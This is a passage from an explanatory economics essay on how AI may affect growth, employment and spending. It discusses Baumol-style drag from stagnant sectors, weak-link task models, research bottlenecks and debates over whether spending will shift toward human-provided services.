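In the baseline, formal employment grows as long as the first elasticity, which measures how easily AI replaces workers, is below about 1.35. Firms replace some workers, but cheaper AI also lets them expand and buy more machinery. If households switch between goods more readily, with an elasticity of 1.5, the limit rises to about 1.88, because more buyers move to formal goods as they become cheaper, and formal firms need more workers. If the first elasticity is 1.5, formal employment therefore falls in the baseline but rises when households switch more readily.

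In the model, formal employment falls at first if households want the two kinds of goods together (an elasticity of 0.44), even if AI mostly helps formal workers. Higher incomes raise demand for informal services such as street food or repairs, which can expand only by hiring many more people, and this pushes up wages.

Informal work also grows in both baseline cases, including the one in which AI creates formal jobs, because people with more money buy more local services. A rise in informal employment is therefore weak evidence that AI has displaced workers. Wages also rise in both cases, but nearly four times as much when AI mostly helps workers. Montes-Rojas and colleagues calculate these very small effects with an approximation that works for small changes, so multiplying them by 90 would not show the effect of a 90% price cut. No direct estimates exist for Latin America of how easily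 AI replaces workers.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Economy and period | Assumed effect of AI | σ between consumer goods | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States, 10 years | 30% gain in exposed tasks | varies | up to 0.9 points a year of productivity growth |
| Lennox and Dixon | Australia, about 20 years | 56% of tasks use AI | 0.9 | GDP up 29.8% |
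| Liu | stylised economy, 100 years | productivity growth in high-skill services rises from 2% to 3% a year | 0.5 | real income up 2.4% |
| Montes-Rojas and colleagues | typical Latin American economy, 5 years | AI becomes 1% cheaper | 0.95 | formal jobs rise or fall |

Much of the gap in growth comes from capital. Direct productivity gains account for only 10.1 points of the Australian GDP gain, or about 0.5% a year, below the American upper estimate of 0.9%. The rest comes mostly from additional buildings and equipment, and Australians have to give up consumption to pay for them. Liu's model has no capital, and in its lowest-growth scenario it confines AI's benefits to a small sector.

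Whether professional services gain or lose workers depends on who buys the services. Australian professional firms add some staff because mines, builders and manufacturers expand and need engineers and consultants. Liu leaves out sales between firms and acknowledges that this may understate demand for high-skill services. None of the four models lets AI suppliers keep prices high, so if only a few companies control the best systems, all four probably overstate how much of the saving reaches buyers.

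The models differ most on hospitals and schools, which lose workers in the Australian model but in Liu's belong to the sector that eventually employs most people. Lennox and Dixon assume that AI helps nurses and teachers a good deal and that rising incomes do not shift spending towards their services. Liu assumes that productivity grows more slowly in these services and that rising incomes shift spending towards them more than towards any other sector. If AI does make care and teaching much more productive, the Australian result is more plausible in countries where people already get most of the treatment and schooling they want. Where many still go without, demand has more room to grow, and hospitals and schools could hire more people even as each worker gets more done.

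## How sectors that stay expensive limit growth

If the price of software falls by 90 percent while nursing homes and building sites work as before, the economy grows quickly at first. People then spend a smaller share of their money on software, so further progress there adds less to overall growth. Baumol concluded in 1967 that such an economy would eventually almost stop growing, and Nordhaus later found that the rising share of industries with stagnant productivity had already slowed American productivity growth. AI raises the same problem because it may speed up some services far more than others.

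### Growth as a weighted average

For total factor productivity,

aggregate productivity growth = sum over all sectors of (share of value added × productivity growth)

The shares are at current prices. A sector can therefore produce more every year and still count for less, because its price is falling.

In the running example, cognitive services start with 30% of spending, σ is 0.5, and their price falls by 90% relative to everything else. Suppose this takes 20 years and, for simplicity, that productivity elsewhere does not grow. Productivity in cognitive services then grows by about 11.5% a year, compounded continuously.

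| Year | Cognitive services' share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.5% a year |
| 5 | 24% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 15% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.4% |

AI improves at a constant pace, but growth falls by more than half. Real consumption rises by 58%. If the share had stayed at 30%, as it does when σ is 1, growth would have stayed at 3.5% and consumption would have doubled. With a σ of 1.5, the share would have risen to 58% and growth to 6.6%.

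The slow sectors limit how much of the progress in one sector reaches the whole economy. They do not make anyone poorer in this example, since without AI there would have been no growth.

### The drag on American growth since 1949

To measure this effect, Duernecker and colleagues calculated how fast American productivity would have grown if each of 63 industries had kept its average 1948–1952 share. They used each industry's actual productivity growth.

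| United States, 1949–2019 | Actual growth | Growth with fixed shares | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.57% a year | 0.81% a year | 0.24 points |
| Labour productivity | 1.51% a year | 1.67% a year | 0.16 points |

These differences add up. With fixed shares, total factor productivity would have been 18% higher by 2019, and labour productivity about 11% higher.

The drag on labour productivity is smaller partly because many slow-growing industries started with high value added per unit of labour. Workers who moved into them raised average productivity at first, even though productivity there grew slowly afterwards. Many slow-growing industries also added capital faster than other industries, which raised output per worker.

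The drag on total factor productivity was 0.09 percentage points a year in the 1950s, reached 0.48 in the 1980s and fell to 0.13 in the 2010s. The drag therefore helps explain weak productivity growth in the 1980s, but it has not kept getting worse as Baumol feared. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, the same researchers compared 1947–1967 with 1987–2007. Annual productivity growth fell by 0.9 percentage points between the two periods, and they attributed a third of the fall to the changing mix of industries.

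### Luxuries and substitutes within services

Most of the past drag on growth came from the shift from goods to services. That shift has little further to go, so the future drag depends more on which services grow. Duernecker and colleagues call a service industry progressive if its productivity grew faster than the average for services, and stagnant if it grew more slowly. Between 1947 and 2019, productivity grew by 2.35% a year in progressive services and 0.33% in stagnant ones.

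Stagnant services became steadily more expensive relative to progressive services, and their relative price rose faster after about 1970. Their share of spending on services rose until the 1970s and then levelled off. If people needed the two kinds of services in roughly fixed proportions, that share should have grown faster after 1970. The researchers therefore infer that stagnant services are luxuries, so rising incomes increased their share, but are also substitutes for progressive services, so rising prices reduced it. After 1970 these two effects roughly cancelled out.

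Household data support this reading. In 87,017 observations from the Consumer Expenditure Survey, the estimated income elasticity was 1.06 to 1.18 for stagnant services, 1.01 to 1.07 for progressive services, and 0.74 to 0.78 for goods. The researchers call progressive services necessities, but by these estimates they are necessities only relative to stagnant services.

The evidence that progressive and stagnant services are substitutes is less conclusive. When the researchers fitted their model to the whole economy, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 1.029, but a version with an elasticity of exactly 1 and no income effect within services fitted almost as well. They prefer 1.029 because their household estimates were significantly above 1.

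With an elasticity of substitution of 1.029, price changes barely affect how people divide their spending between progressive and stagnant services. If progressive services take 40% of spending on services and become ten times cheaper relative to stagnant ones, their share rises to only about 42%, a far smaller change than in the running example.

### Why stagnant services may not take over

Duernecker and colleagues also prove that when the two kinds of services are substitutes, stagnant services can take over the economy only if their productivity grows faster than a positive minimum rate.

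To see why, suppose productivity growth in stagnant services slows. Their relative price then rises faster, so buyers switch to progressive services. Incomes also grow more slowly, so spending shifts towards luxuries more slowly. Both changes reduce the stagnant share, and if productivity growth is slow enough, that share eventually falls to zero. Stagnant services take over only if their productivity grows fast enough to prevent this, in which case the economy also keeps growing. The result holds however strongly richer people prefer stagnant services, but it requires an elasticity above 1.

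Baumol's economy with almost no growth is therefore impossible in this model. But the proof is about the very long run, and with the fitted values, both kinds of services still employ large numbers of people after several hundred years.

The researchers extended the productivity trends of 1999–2019 for the next 70 years. In their projection, goods' share of value added falls from 20% to 11%, while stagnant services keep about 60% of the service sector. Labour productivity growth slows only from 0.81% a year in 2019–2039 to 0.74% in 2069–2089. If productivity in stagnant services stops growing, labour productivity growth slows from 0.73% to 0.65%.

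The paper compares these declines of 0.07 or 0.08 points with the past drag of 0.16 points, but the past figure is an average over 70 years and the others are differences between two periods. Subtracting the average growth rate for all 70 years, 0.78%, from the rate in the first decade, 0.82%, gives a closer comparison and puts the future drag at only about 0.04 points a year.

The forecast depends on how the service sector is divided. Using six kinds of services instead of two doubled the slowdown to 0.14 points, and none of the fitted substitution parameters was above 1. Growth still stayed well above zero, so the mild forecast does not rest entirely on people replacing stagnant services with progressive ones. It also reflects that goods production is already a small part of the economy and cannot shrink much further.

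The changing mix of industries may slow growth more in Europe than in the United States. In *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe*, Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) estimated that it had reduced productivity growth in 14 EU countries by about 0.4 percentage points a year since 1970, and projected a reduction of about 0.35 points a year over the following ten years. Productivity in European services grows by only 0.6% a year, and the model predicts that the most stagnant services will gain share. The same method projected a negligible drag for the United States.

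### Which stagnant services AI could speed up

All these forecasts assume that each group of services will keep improving at its past pace. AI could change that pace for many services, because both the fast-improving and the slow-improving groups include cognitive services.

| Service industry | Productivity growth, 1947–2019 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 2.9% a year | progressive |
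| Securities and investments | 2.7% | progressive |
| Insurance | 1.6% | progressive |
| Miscellaneous professional and technical services | 1.3% | progressive |
| Computer systems design | 0.8% | stagnant |
| Banks and other lenders | 0.8% | stagnant |
| Outpatient health care | 0.7% | stagnant |
| Education | 0.7% | stagnant |
| Legal services | 0.4% | stagnant |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | 0.1% | stagnant |
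| Restaurants and bars | −0.5% | stagnant |

Small differences in this table mean little, because statisticians struggle to measure quality. For example, if expensive restaurants with many waiters replace cheap ones and the price index doesn't account for the better food and service, measured productivity falls.

A modest improvement can be enough to move a service from one group to the other. Average growth for all services was 1.24% a year, and legal services would have passed it by growing an extra 0.9 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that extra growth adds up to about 19%, far less than the tenfold rise in the running example. Banks, software contractors and much of education could plausibly improve as much, although their gains would also raise the average.

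Service industries have changed groups before, but mostly from progressive to stagnant. From 1947–1983 to 1983–2019, 11 of the 37 service industries made that change, while four moved from stagnant to progressive.

Manual work is likely to stay slow until robots can do it. A hospital could use AI to read scans and write notes, but someone still has to wash and lift patients. Construction also depends on manual work, but Duernecker and colleagues count it as goods production, so their stagnant group leaves out one of the largest activities that AI may not speed up much.

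If law and banking became progressive, the remaining stagnant services would be mostly care, restaurants, transport and government. People could replace some of these with progressive services, for example by watching a film at home instead of going out to eat. They seem less likely to replace nursing with software. The elasticity of 1.029 comes from a period when the stagnant group included lawyers and banks, so it may be too high for the remaining services.

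AI could still raise growth a good deal. If AI added 5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in professional services, finance and information, which make up about 23% of GDP, the economy would at first grow about 1.15 points faster. With a σ of 0.5, these sectors' share of GDP would fall to about 15% after 20 years, and the boost would shrink to about 0.8 points. That loss of nearly 0.4 points is larger than the average drag since 1949.

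### Productivity by sector up to 2025

American output per hour rose by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, according to Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group. If the faster rate lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. But the faster growth began when spending on AI was still small, and Syverson notes that new businesses and job changes had also increased during the pandemic.

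Comparing sectors tests more directly whether AI is making some services progressive. AI use is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Syverson multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked to find the sector's contribution to national growth. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the sector's use of AI in 2025.

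Contributions rose more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity growth rose sharply despite little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky.

The test is also limited because a sector's contribution can rise when it employs a larger share of workers, even if its productivity grows no faster than before. In addition, most of the period from 2019 to 2025 came before companies used AI agents on a large scale.

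The statistics may miss early gains as well. To use AI effectively, companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Statisticians count the cost but mostly do not count the result as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Syverson and two co-authors found that with earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade. The data to 2025 would therefore look much the same whether or not AI had begun to speed up cognitive services.

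### Weak links among tasks

Bottlenecks also arise within a single product. A builder who gets free architectural drawings still has to lay the bricks. Economists call these bottleneck tasks weak links. They also call the idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy. It builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In that model, growth can explode if machines take over every task, but a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold it back.

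In Jones and Tonetti's version, output depends on many tasks:

output^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over tasks of (weight × task output^((σ−1)/σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Each task's share of total cost equals its share of the sum on the right. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit. If tasks that make up a share *s* of costs become free and nothing else changes, the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its old value, and

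new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP (half of labour's two-thirds share).

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.7% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (33% of GDP) | +14% | +19% | +50% | +238% |

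They prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

That figure holds only if the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing else, as in the last section's case where lawyers and programmers can't change occupations. If all the resources that AI frees were equally useful in the remaining tasks, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain would be about 78%. The real gain should lie between these two figures, because former analysts would need training and tools to become nurses or electricians.

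The difference is larger when AI takes over more tasks. If AI made 95% of tasks free, the formula would give a 3.6-fold rise in output at a σ of 0.3. If people had done all the tasks before and then all moved to the remaining 5%, those tasks would get twenty times as much labour, and output would rise about 72-fold. After that, growth would depend on how fast people got better at the tasks they still did.

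### How strong the weak links are

The choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters as much as the movement of workers. Jones and Tonetti base their choice on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because the studies also capture machines taking over new tasks.

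Computers provide a second piece of evidence. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share should fall if computers keep getting better at the same tasks and σ is below 1. The earlier rise fits the model only if computers were also taking over new tasks quickly enough.

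Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much. However, they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If businesses actually automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

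Their forecasts vary widely with the kind of technology AI turns out to be. If it continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is not a literal prediction, but it shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

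Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that past data can settle this. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge. In practice, companies would have a strong reason to direct research at whatever task was holding them back. If that task were lifting patients, for example, better AI could speed up the design of a robot to do it. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce, and tasks that people and AI do together. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

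### Untested ideas in science

Scientific research already shows signs of a bottleneck. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

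AI helps much less in the laboratory, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). ChatGPT usage data fit this pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. If a biologist can think of ten times as many experiments but run no more of them, the extra ideas help only by letting the biologist choose better experiments. That could still be valuable, but the survey did not measure how many discoveries scientists made.

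The bottleneck differs between fields. In mathematics, programs such as Lean can check a proof automatically, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits with removing a critical constraint. This supports Coey's view that people can remove some bottlenecks once doing so is worthwhile. Medicine supports Jones and Tonetti's view that others will last, because a clinical trial still has to recruit patients and follow their outcomes. AI may help find suitable patients faster by searching medical records, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up.

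### Slow growth and large gains

Even if the slow sectors hold growth down, life could still change a great deal. Coey (2025) illustrates this with an economy that produces only houses and computer code, which people want in equal amounts. At first, half the workers build houses and half write code. Productivity in coding then rises without limit while productivity in building stays the same. Workers move into building until almost everyone is there. Growth then falls to zero, but by that point the country produces twice as many houses and twice as much code as before.

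Coey argues that low growth in a world with abundant code is very different from low growth today. In that world, growth is low because code has become so cheap that it has little weight in the average. He compares this with Nordhaus's example of artificial light.

The size of the gain depends on which prices one uses. In the running example, people end up with about four times as many cognitive services and 26% more of everything else. Their total consumption rises by 107% when valued at the original prices, but by only 37% at the final prices, which give cognitive services little weight. The 58% in the growth table comes from updating the prices continuously, and it matches the gain in living standards as long as spending shares don't depend on income.

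This is a good answer to anyone who expects life to stay much the same because growth will eventually be slow, but a weaker one to someone who expects slow growth from the start. Coey concedes in a footnote that adding up each year's growth gives the total gain under that same condition. If growth never rises, the total gain must be small, unless the statistics miss new products and better quality or people's priorities change as they get richer. Both can happen, but someone has to show that their effects are large enough to make the total gain large.

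The objection also doesn't establish how large the gain would be. If cognitive services became free in the running example and workers could move between sectors, consumption would rise by 43% if people wanted everything in fixed proportions (σ = 0), by 104% with a σ of 0.5, and 35-fold with a σ of 0.9. Coey expects inventors to raise σ over time by finding substitutes for whatever stays expensive, much as recordings partly replaced live music. This is plausible for entertainment but less so for housing.

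Gains can also differ widely between people. A pensioner with a fixed income who spends only 5% of it on cognitive services, directly or through other products, would gain about 7% from the price fall instead of 58%. Coey mentions such differences and the effect of slow growth on public finances, but does not work them out. Governments have promised pensions and taken on debt expecting taxable incomes to keep rising, and free software would not help them pay the pensions or repay the debt.

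## Whether spending moves to goods that need a human provider

Nursing care and construction stay expensive only while machines can't do the work. A concert or a church service could stay expensive even after machines can perform it, because a machine's version would be a different product. The economist Philip Trammell, writing for Forethought, calls such things human-intrinsic goods, because people value them partly for having a human provider. The economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy that supplies them the relational sector. Imas expects people to spend much of what they save on automated goods there, but Trammell doubts that they will in the long run.

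### From cheaper goods to work done by people

Imas starts with commodities, products whose value does not depend on who made them. People once knew the weaver who made their shirts. Factories ended that, and AI could remove people from commodity production altogether. Commodities would then become cheaper. This would make buyers richer, and as people get richer they shift their spending towards things with a high income elasticity. Imas thinks these will mostly be things whose value comes partly from the person providing them, such as care, teaching, therapy, hospitality, crafts and live performance. Automation can't make these cheaper without changing what they are, so if σ is below 1, the Baumol effect raises their share of spending further, and workers move into providing them.

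In the running example, relational services start with 20% of spending, cognitive services with 30% and everything else with 50%. If the price of cognitive services falls by 90% and σ is 0.5, the price effect alone raises the relational share to 25%. If relational services are also luxuries, with an income parameter 0.65 above the rest, the share rises to about 28%. The price effect therefore accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points, whereas Imas puts more weight on the income effect because Comin and colleagues attribute about three quarters of past shifts to it.

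His opening example is Starbucks. Machines can make coffee, and for years the company automated its shops and ran them with fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats with persuading customers to stay. This is one company's judgement about today's machines, and some of the improvements, such as the seats, didn't depend on staff, but it shows a firm paying for staff it had tried to do without.

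Imas also argues that demand for relational goods won't soon be satisfied. Following the literary theorist René Girard, he says that people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. This desire depends on comparison with other people, so a general rise in income does not satisfy it. He thinks a collapse in total demand is unlikely for the same reason.

He limits the argument to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change, and sees a more worrying future for poorer countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones. He claims that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share of total income will rise or even hold steady. He accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income.

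### What people pay for exclusivity

Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value a product more when others can't get it. When participants learned that a random subset of people would have no chance to obtain the product, their willingness to pay for the same product roughly doubled. Participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the exclusion was random, so they could not infer anything from it about the product's quality. In auctions, randomly barring some people from bidding raised the others' bids and increased the seller's expected revenue by more than adding bidders did.

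These experiments show that people value having what others lack, which is different from valuing human work. Goods can be scarce without human work, since a company can sell only ten copies of a machine-made watch, and the number of beaches is naturally limited.

In newer work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI involvement the description mentioned and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. Imas concludes that people see anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies exist.

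The 44% premium is for exclusivity, not human authorship, so the experiment does not measure how much more people would pay for an ordinary human-made print. The premium for AI-made prints was about half as large. A bid for one picture is also weak evidence of how people would divide a whole budget between pictures, cars and holidays.

The preference for human work depends on knowing who did it. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI images in similar styles. In a pretest, participants generally couldn't tell them apart, even when they felt sure they could, so any difference in how they valued the pictures came from the labels. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) reports the same preference for human work. Without reliable labels, sellers could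 pass off machine-made work as human and collect the premium. Many of Deezer's listeners, for example, had AI songs in their playlists without knowing it. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to appear.

### An example in which labour takes nearly everything

Trammell's essay came before Imas's, and it asks about a more distant future, in which machines can do everything that people can. Most economic models predict that labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Trammell begins with an example in which it rises towards 100% instead. People consume machine-made goods *K* and human work *L*, and their satisfaction is

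*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

The preference for human work here is mild, because machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1, and people can live well without any human work.

In a market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, because buyers would otherwise gain by switching. One more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^(−*K*) and one more unit of human work is worth e^(−*L*), so

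labour's share = *L*e^(−*L*) ÷ (*L*e^(−*L*) + 10*K*e^(−*K*))

The number of people doesn't grow when the number of machines does, so *L* stays at 1.

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Value of one more unit of *K* | Value of one more unit of *L* | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity cuts the value of another unit by far more than half, so total spending on them falls even as their quantity grows. The same is true of any formula that puts an upper limit on satisfaction from these goods.

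Human work is also a luxury in this example. Suppose *K* is 5 and almost everyone has a budget of 1. A person with a budget below 0.38 spends nothing on human work, while a person with an enormous budget spends about five sixths of it on human work, such as that of musicians and tutors. As budgets grow, everyone else would come to spend like the rich, provided nothing new is invented.

### Other uses for the money

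The result depends on human work being the only thing that stays scarce. If the example also includes a natural beach, as scarce and as well liked as human work, labour's share when *K* is 10 drops from 99% to about 50%. With nine such goods it drops to 10%. Trammell's list of scarce goods includes natural resources, historical artefacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, patented products, and new inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. Neither these goods nor human performance dominates the economy today. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and the wages paid there come to less than 0.6%.

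People may also keep wanting more of some things that machines supply. Contests such as lawsuits and wars can keep spending high, some people would pay almost without limit for extra years of life, and a committed philanthropist can always find another use for money. In principle, one person with such wants who kept accumulating capital could push labour's share of income towards zero, but only with a vast fortune, no taxes, and no heirs who would use the money differently.

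The desire for status need not create jobs either. Rich people can compete by hiring large staffs, but also by owning things that others admire, such as a football club, a newspaper or a rocket company. Some compete over who has the most wealth. Trammell expects people who compete through investment to own a growing share of all wealth, because they keep their money invested while others spend theirs. Imas and Madarász's experiments can't settle whether the desire for status will create jobs, because owning a company can be as exclusive as hiring staff.

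#### Limits on time

Enjoying a human provider usually takes time, and better machines make that time more valuable. Trammell changes the example to

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

where *L* is now the fraction of their time that people spend with a human provider and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Moving an hour from machines to people gains 1 and loses *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)). If *N* is 2, nobody chooses any human company once *K* passes about 0.7, even if it is free. Many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and Trammell thinks that rich people among them would turn down the driver at any price. Appetite, physical stamina and space at home impose similar limits, since a hand-made chair takes up the place of a more comfortable one.

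This argument is strong for taxi rides and weaker for other services. A patient spends the same hour in treatment whether a nurse or a robot provides it. Trammell acknowledges that a three-minute song can take a musician years of work. The formula also assumes that an hour with a machine can be better than an hour with a person in every way except human presence, but human presence may be most of what people want from therapy, worship or a sports team.

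In one version of Imas's argument, a small number of very rich owners support everyone else by buying relational services. Time limits weaken this version because each owner has only 24 hours a day to be taught, nursed and entertained. The sector could employ far more people if the gains from AI reached ordinary households.

### New products and the rising ceiling

The example above caps the satisfaction from machine-made goods at 10 units, but in practice inventions raise the cap. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who reasons that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will then spend all their money on singers. A thousand years of growth later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because cars and telephones offer things that no number of horses could.

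Soft drinks are a smaller example. Original Coca-Cola had more than 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% now. The company was in a stronger position than workers are, because it could limit its supply and nobody else could sell the same drink. Its share still fell because other companies kept introducing new drinks. If they had only produced more of one existing rival drink, that drink's price would have collapsed and Coca-Cola's share would have grown, as labour's does in the earlier example.

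To include inventions, Trammell lets the ceiling *N* change:

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

One more unit of machine-made goods is now worth e^(−*K*/*N*). If *N* grows in proportion to *K*, this value stays constant, so spending on machine-made goods grows in proportion to their quantity. If *L* = 1 and *N* = *K*, labour's share is 1/(1 + *K*).

| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Labour's share if the ceiling stays at 2 | Labour's share if the ceiling rises with *K* |
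|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 47% | 17% |
| 10 | 85% | 9% |

The preference for human work is the same in both columns, so invention alone reverses the result.

Invention has to be fast to do this. If the ceiling rises only with the square root of *K*, labour's share falls from 33% to about 26% when *K* is 10, but climbs to 81% when *K* is 100. Trammell responds that if people value new products, they will pay for invention, which machines would do in this future. Spending could then move from ordinary machine-made goods to research without going to workers. American spending on research and development has grown from less than 1% of GDP before 1950 to 3.5%, while the share spent on live music has not risen comparably. So far, though, much of the research money has gone to human researchers.

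New products have not reduced the need for labour in the past. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) explain why labour has kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation, using a model in which demand keeps moving towards more sophisticated goods. When cars replaced horses, for example, people had to build the cars. Trammell's reversal therefore depends on whether machines can design and make new products without people from the start. AI already does a growing share of research and programming, but it is much further from building and running new factories.

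### Whether today's rich show how everyone will spend

Imas points to the spending of richer households as a preview. In 2022, the highest-income fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. The ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also mentions that billionaires buy hand-made clothes and art and hire people to cook for them.

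*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer 2023) tests this kind of prediction against what happened later. It calculates how much of the price of each of 362 goods and services goes to workers, including workers at suppliers, so the labour in a car includes the steelworkers'. It then combines these figures with household spending records. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products. According to an earlier version (Hubmer 2018), the labour share of household spending is 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th.

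The table uses 1982–2012 averages from Hubmer's *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”* (2023). A ratio of 2 means that the richest quarter of households spend twice as large a share of their budget on the category as the poorest quarter.

| Category | Budget share of richest quarter ÷ poorest quarter | Part of the price that goes to labour |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 2.7 | 66% |
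| Education | 2.4 | 79% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.6 | 71% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.4 | 63% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3 | 73% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.2 | 75% |
| Housing | 0.8 | 17% |
| Information | 0.7 | 49% |
| Utilities | 0.6 | 43% |

The top three categories are the ones Imas has in mind. But labour-intensive does not mean human-intrinsic. Professional services are also a luxury with a high labour content, and clients mostly want the contract or the tax return, not the company of the person who prepares it. AI could remove much of that labour while rich households go on buying the service. (The supplement puts the income elasticity of professional and technical services at about 1.34. That is some evidence that they are mild luxuries for households, although the category makes up only 1% of the household budgets in the survey.)

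Much of the pattern also has little to do with personal service. By the supplement's figures, about half of the link between income and labour content comes from housing, which takes a smaller share of rich households' budgets and pays little to labour. Education, health care, entertainment, hotels and restaurants together account for about a fifth, or perhaps three tenths if health care includes what insurers and governments pay. The link does not depend entirely on housing, since Hubmer finds that it remains when any one sector is left out. But it almost disappears when spending is divided only into services and manufactured goods, so the long shift from goods to services is poor evidence that spending moves towards human work as people get richer.

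As Americans grew richer, their spending shifted towards the labour-intensive products that the rich already favoured. Between 1982 and 2012, changes in what Americans bought raised labour's share of consumer spending by 3.0 percentage points. If prices and technology stayed the same, doubling real income would raise that share by roughly 4 points. But over the same 30 years, the labour content of products fell, which lowered the share by 8.5 points, for a net fall of 5.5 points.

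Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment. Labour content fell most in products that rely heavily on equipment, which suggests that firms replaced workers with cheaper machines. His main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 1.4, so a fall in the price of capital lowers labour's share. Before 1982, the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 3% a year, and growing demand for labour-intensive products roughly offset the effect. After 1982, the relative price fell by about 6% a year, too fast for that demand to offset. If AI cut the price of cognitive work by 90% over ten years, the price would fall by about 21% a year, but cognitive work is only part of the work that firms need.

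Trammell reads the same data as evidence that, within each of the 362 categories, new products that need less labour keep replacing old ones. Streaming and theatre tickets, for example, can both count as entertainment. Hubmer's figures can't separate this from firms making the same product with fewer people. Under either reading, what the rich buy today is a fairly good guide to which categories will grow, but a poor guide to how much human work those categories will involve.

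A truly human-intrinsic good should not undergo this decline, because the human provider is part of the good, as musicians are part of a concert. Whether that helps workers depends on how much education, health care and restaurant spending is human-intrinsic in this strict sense, which Hubmer's data do not measure.

### The decline of artisans

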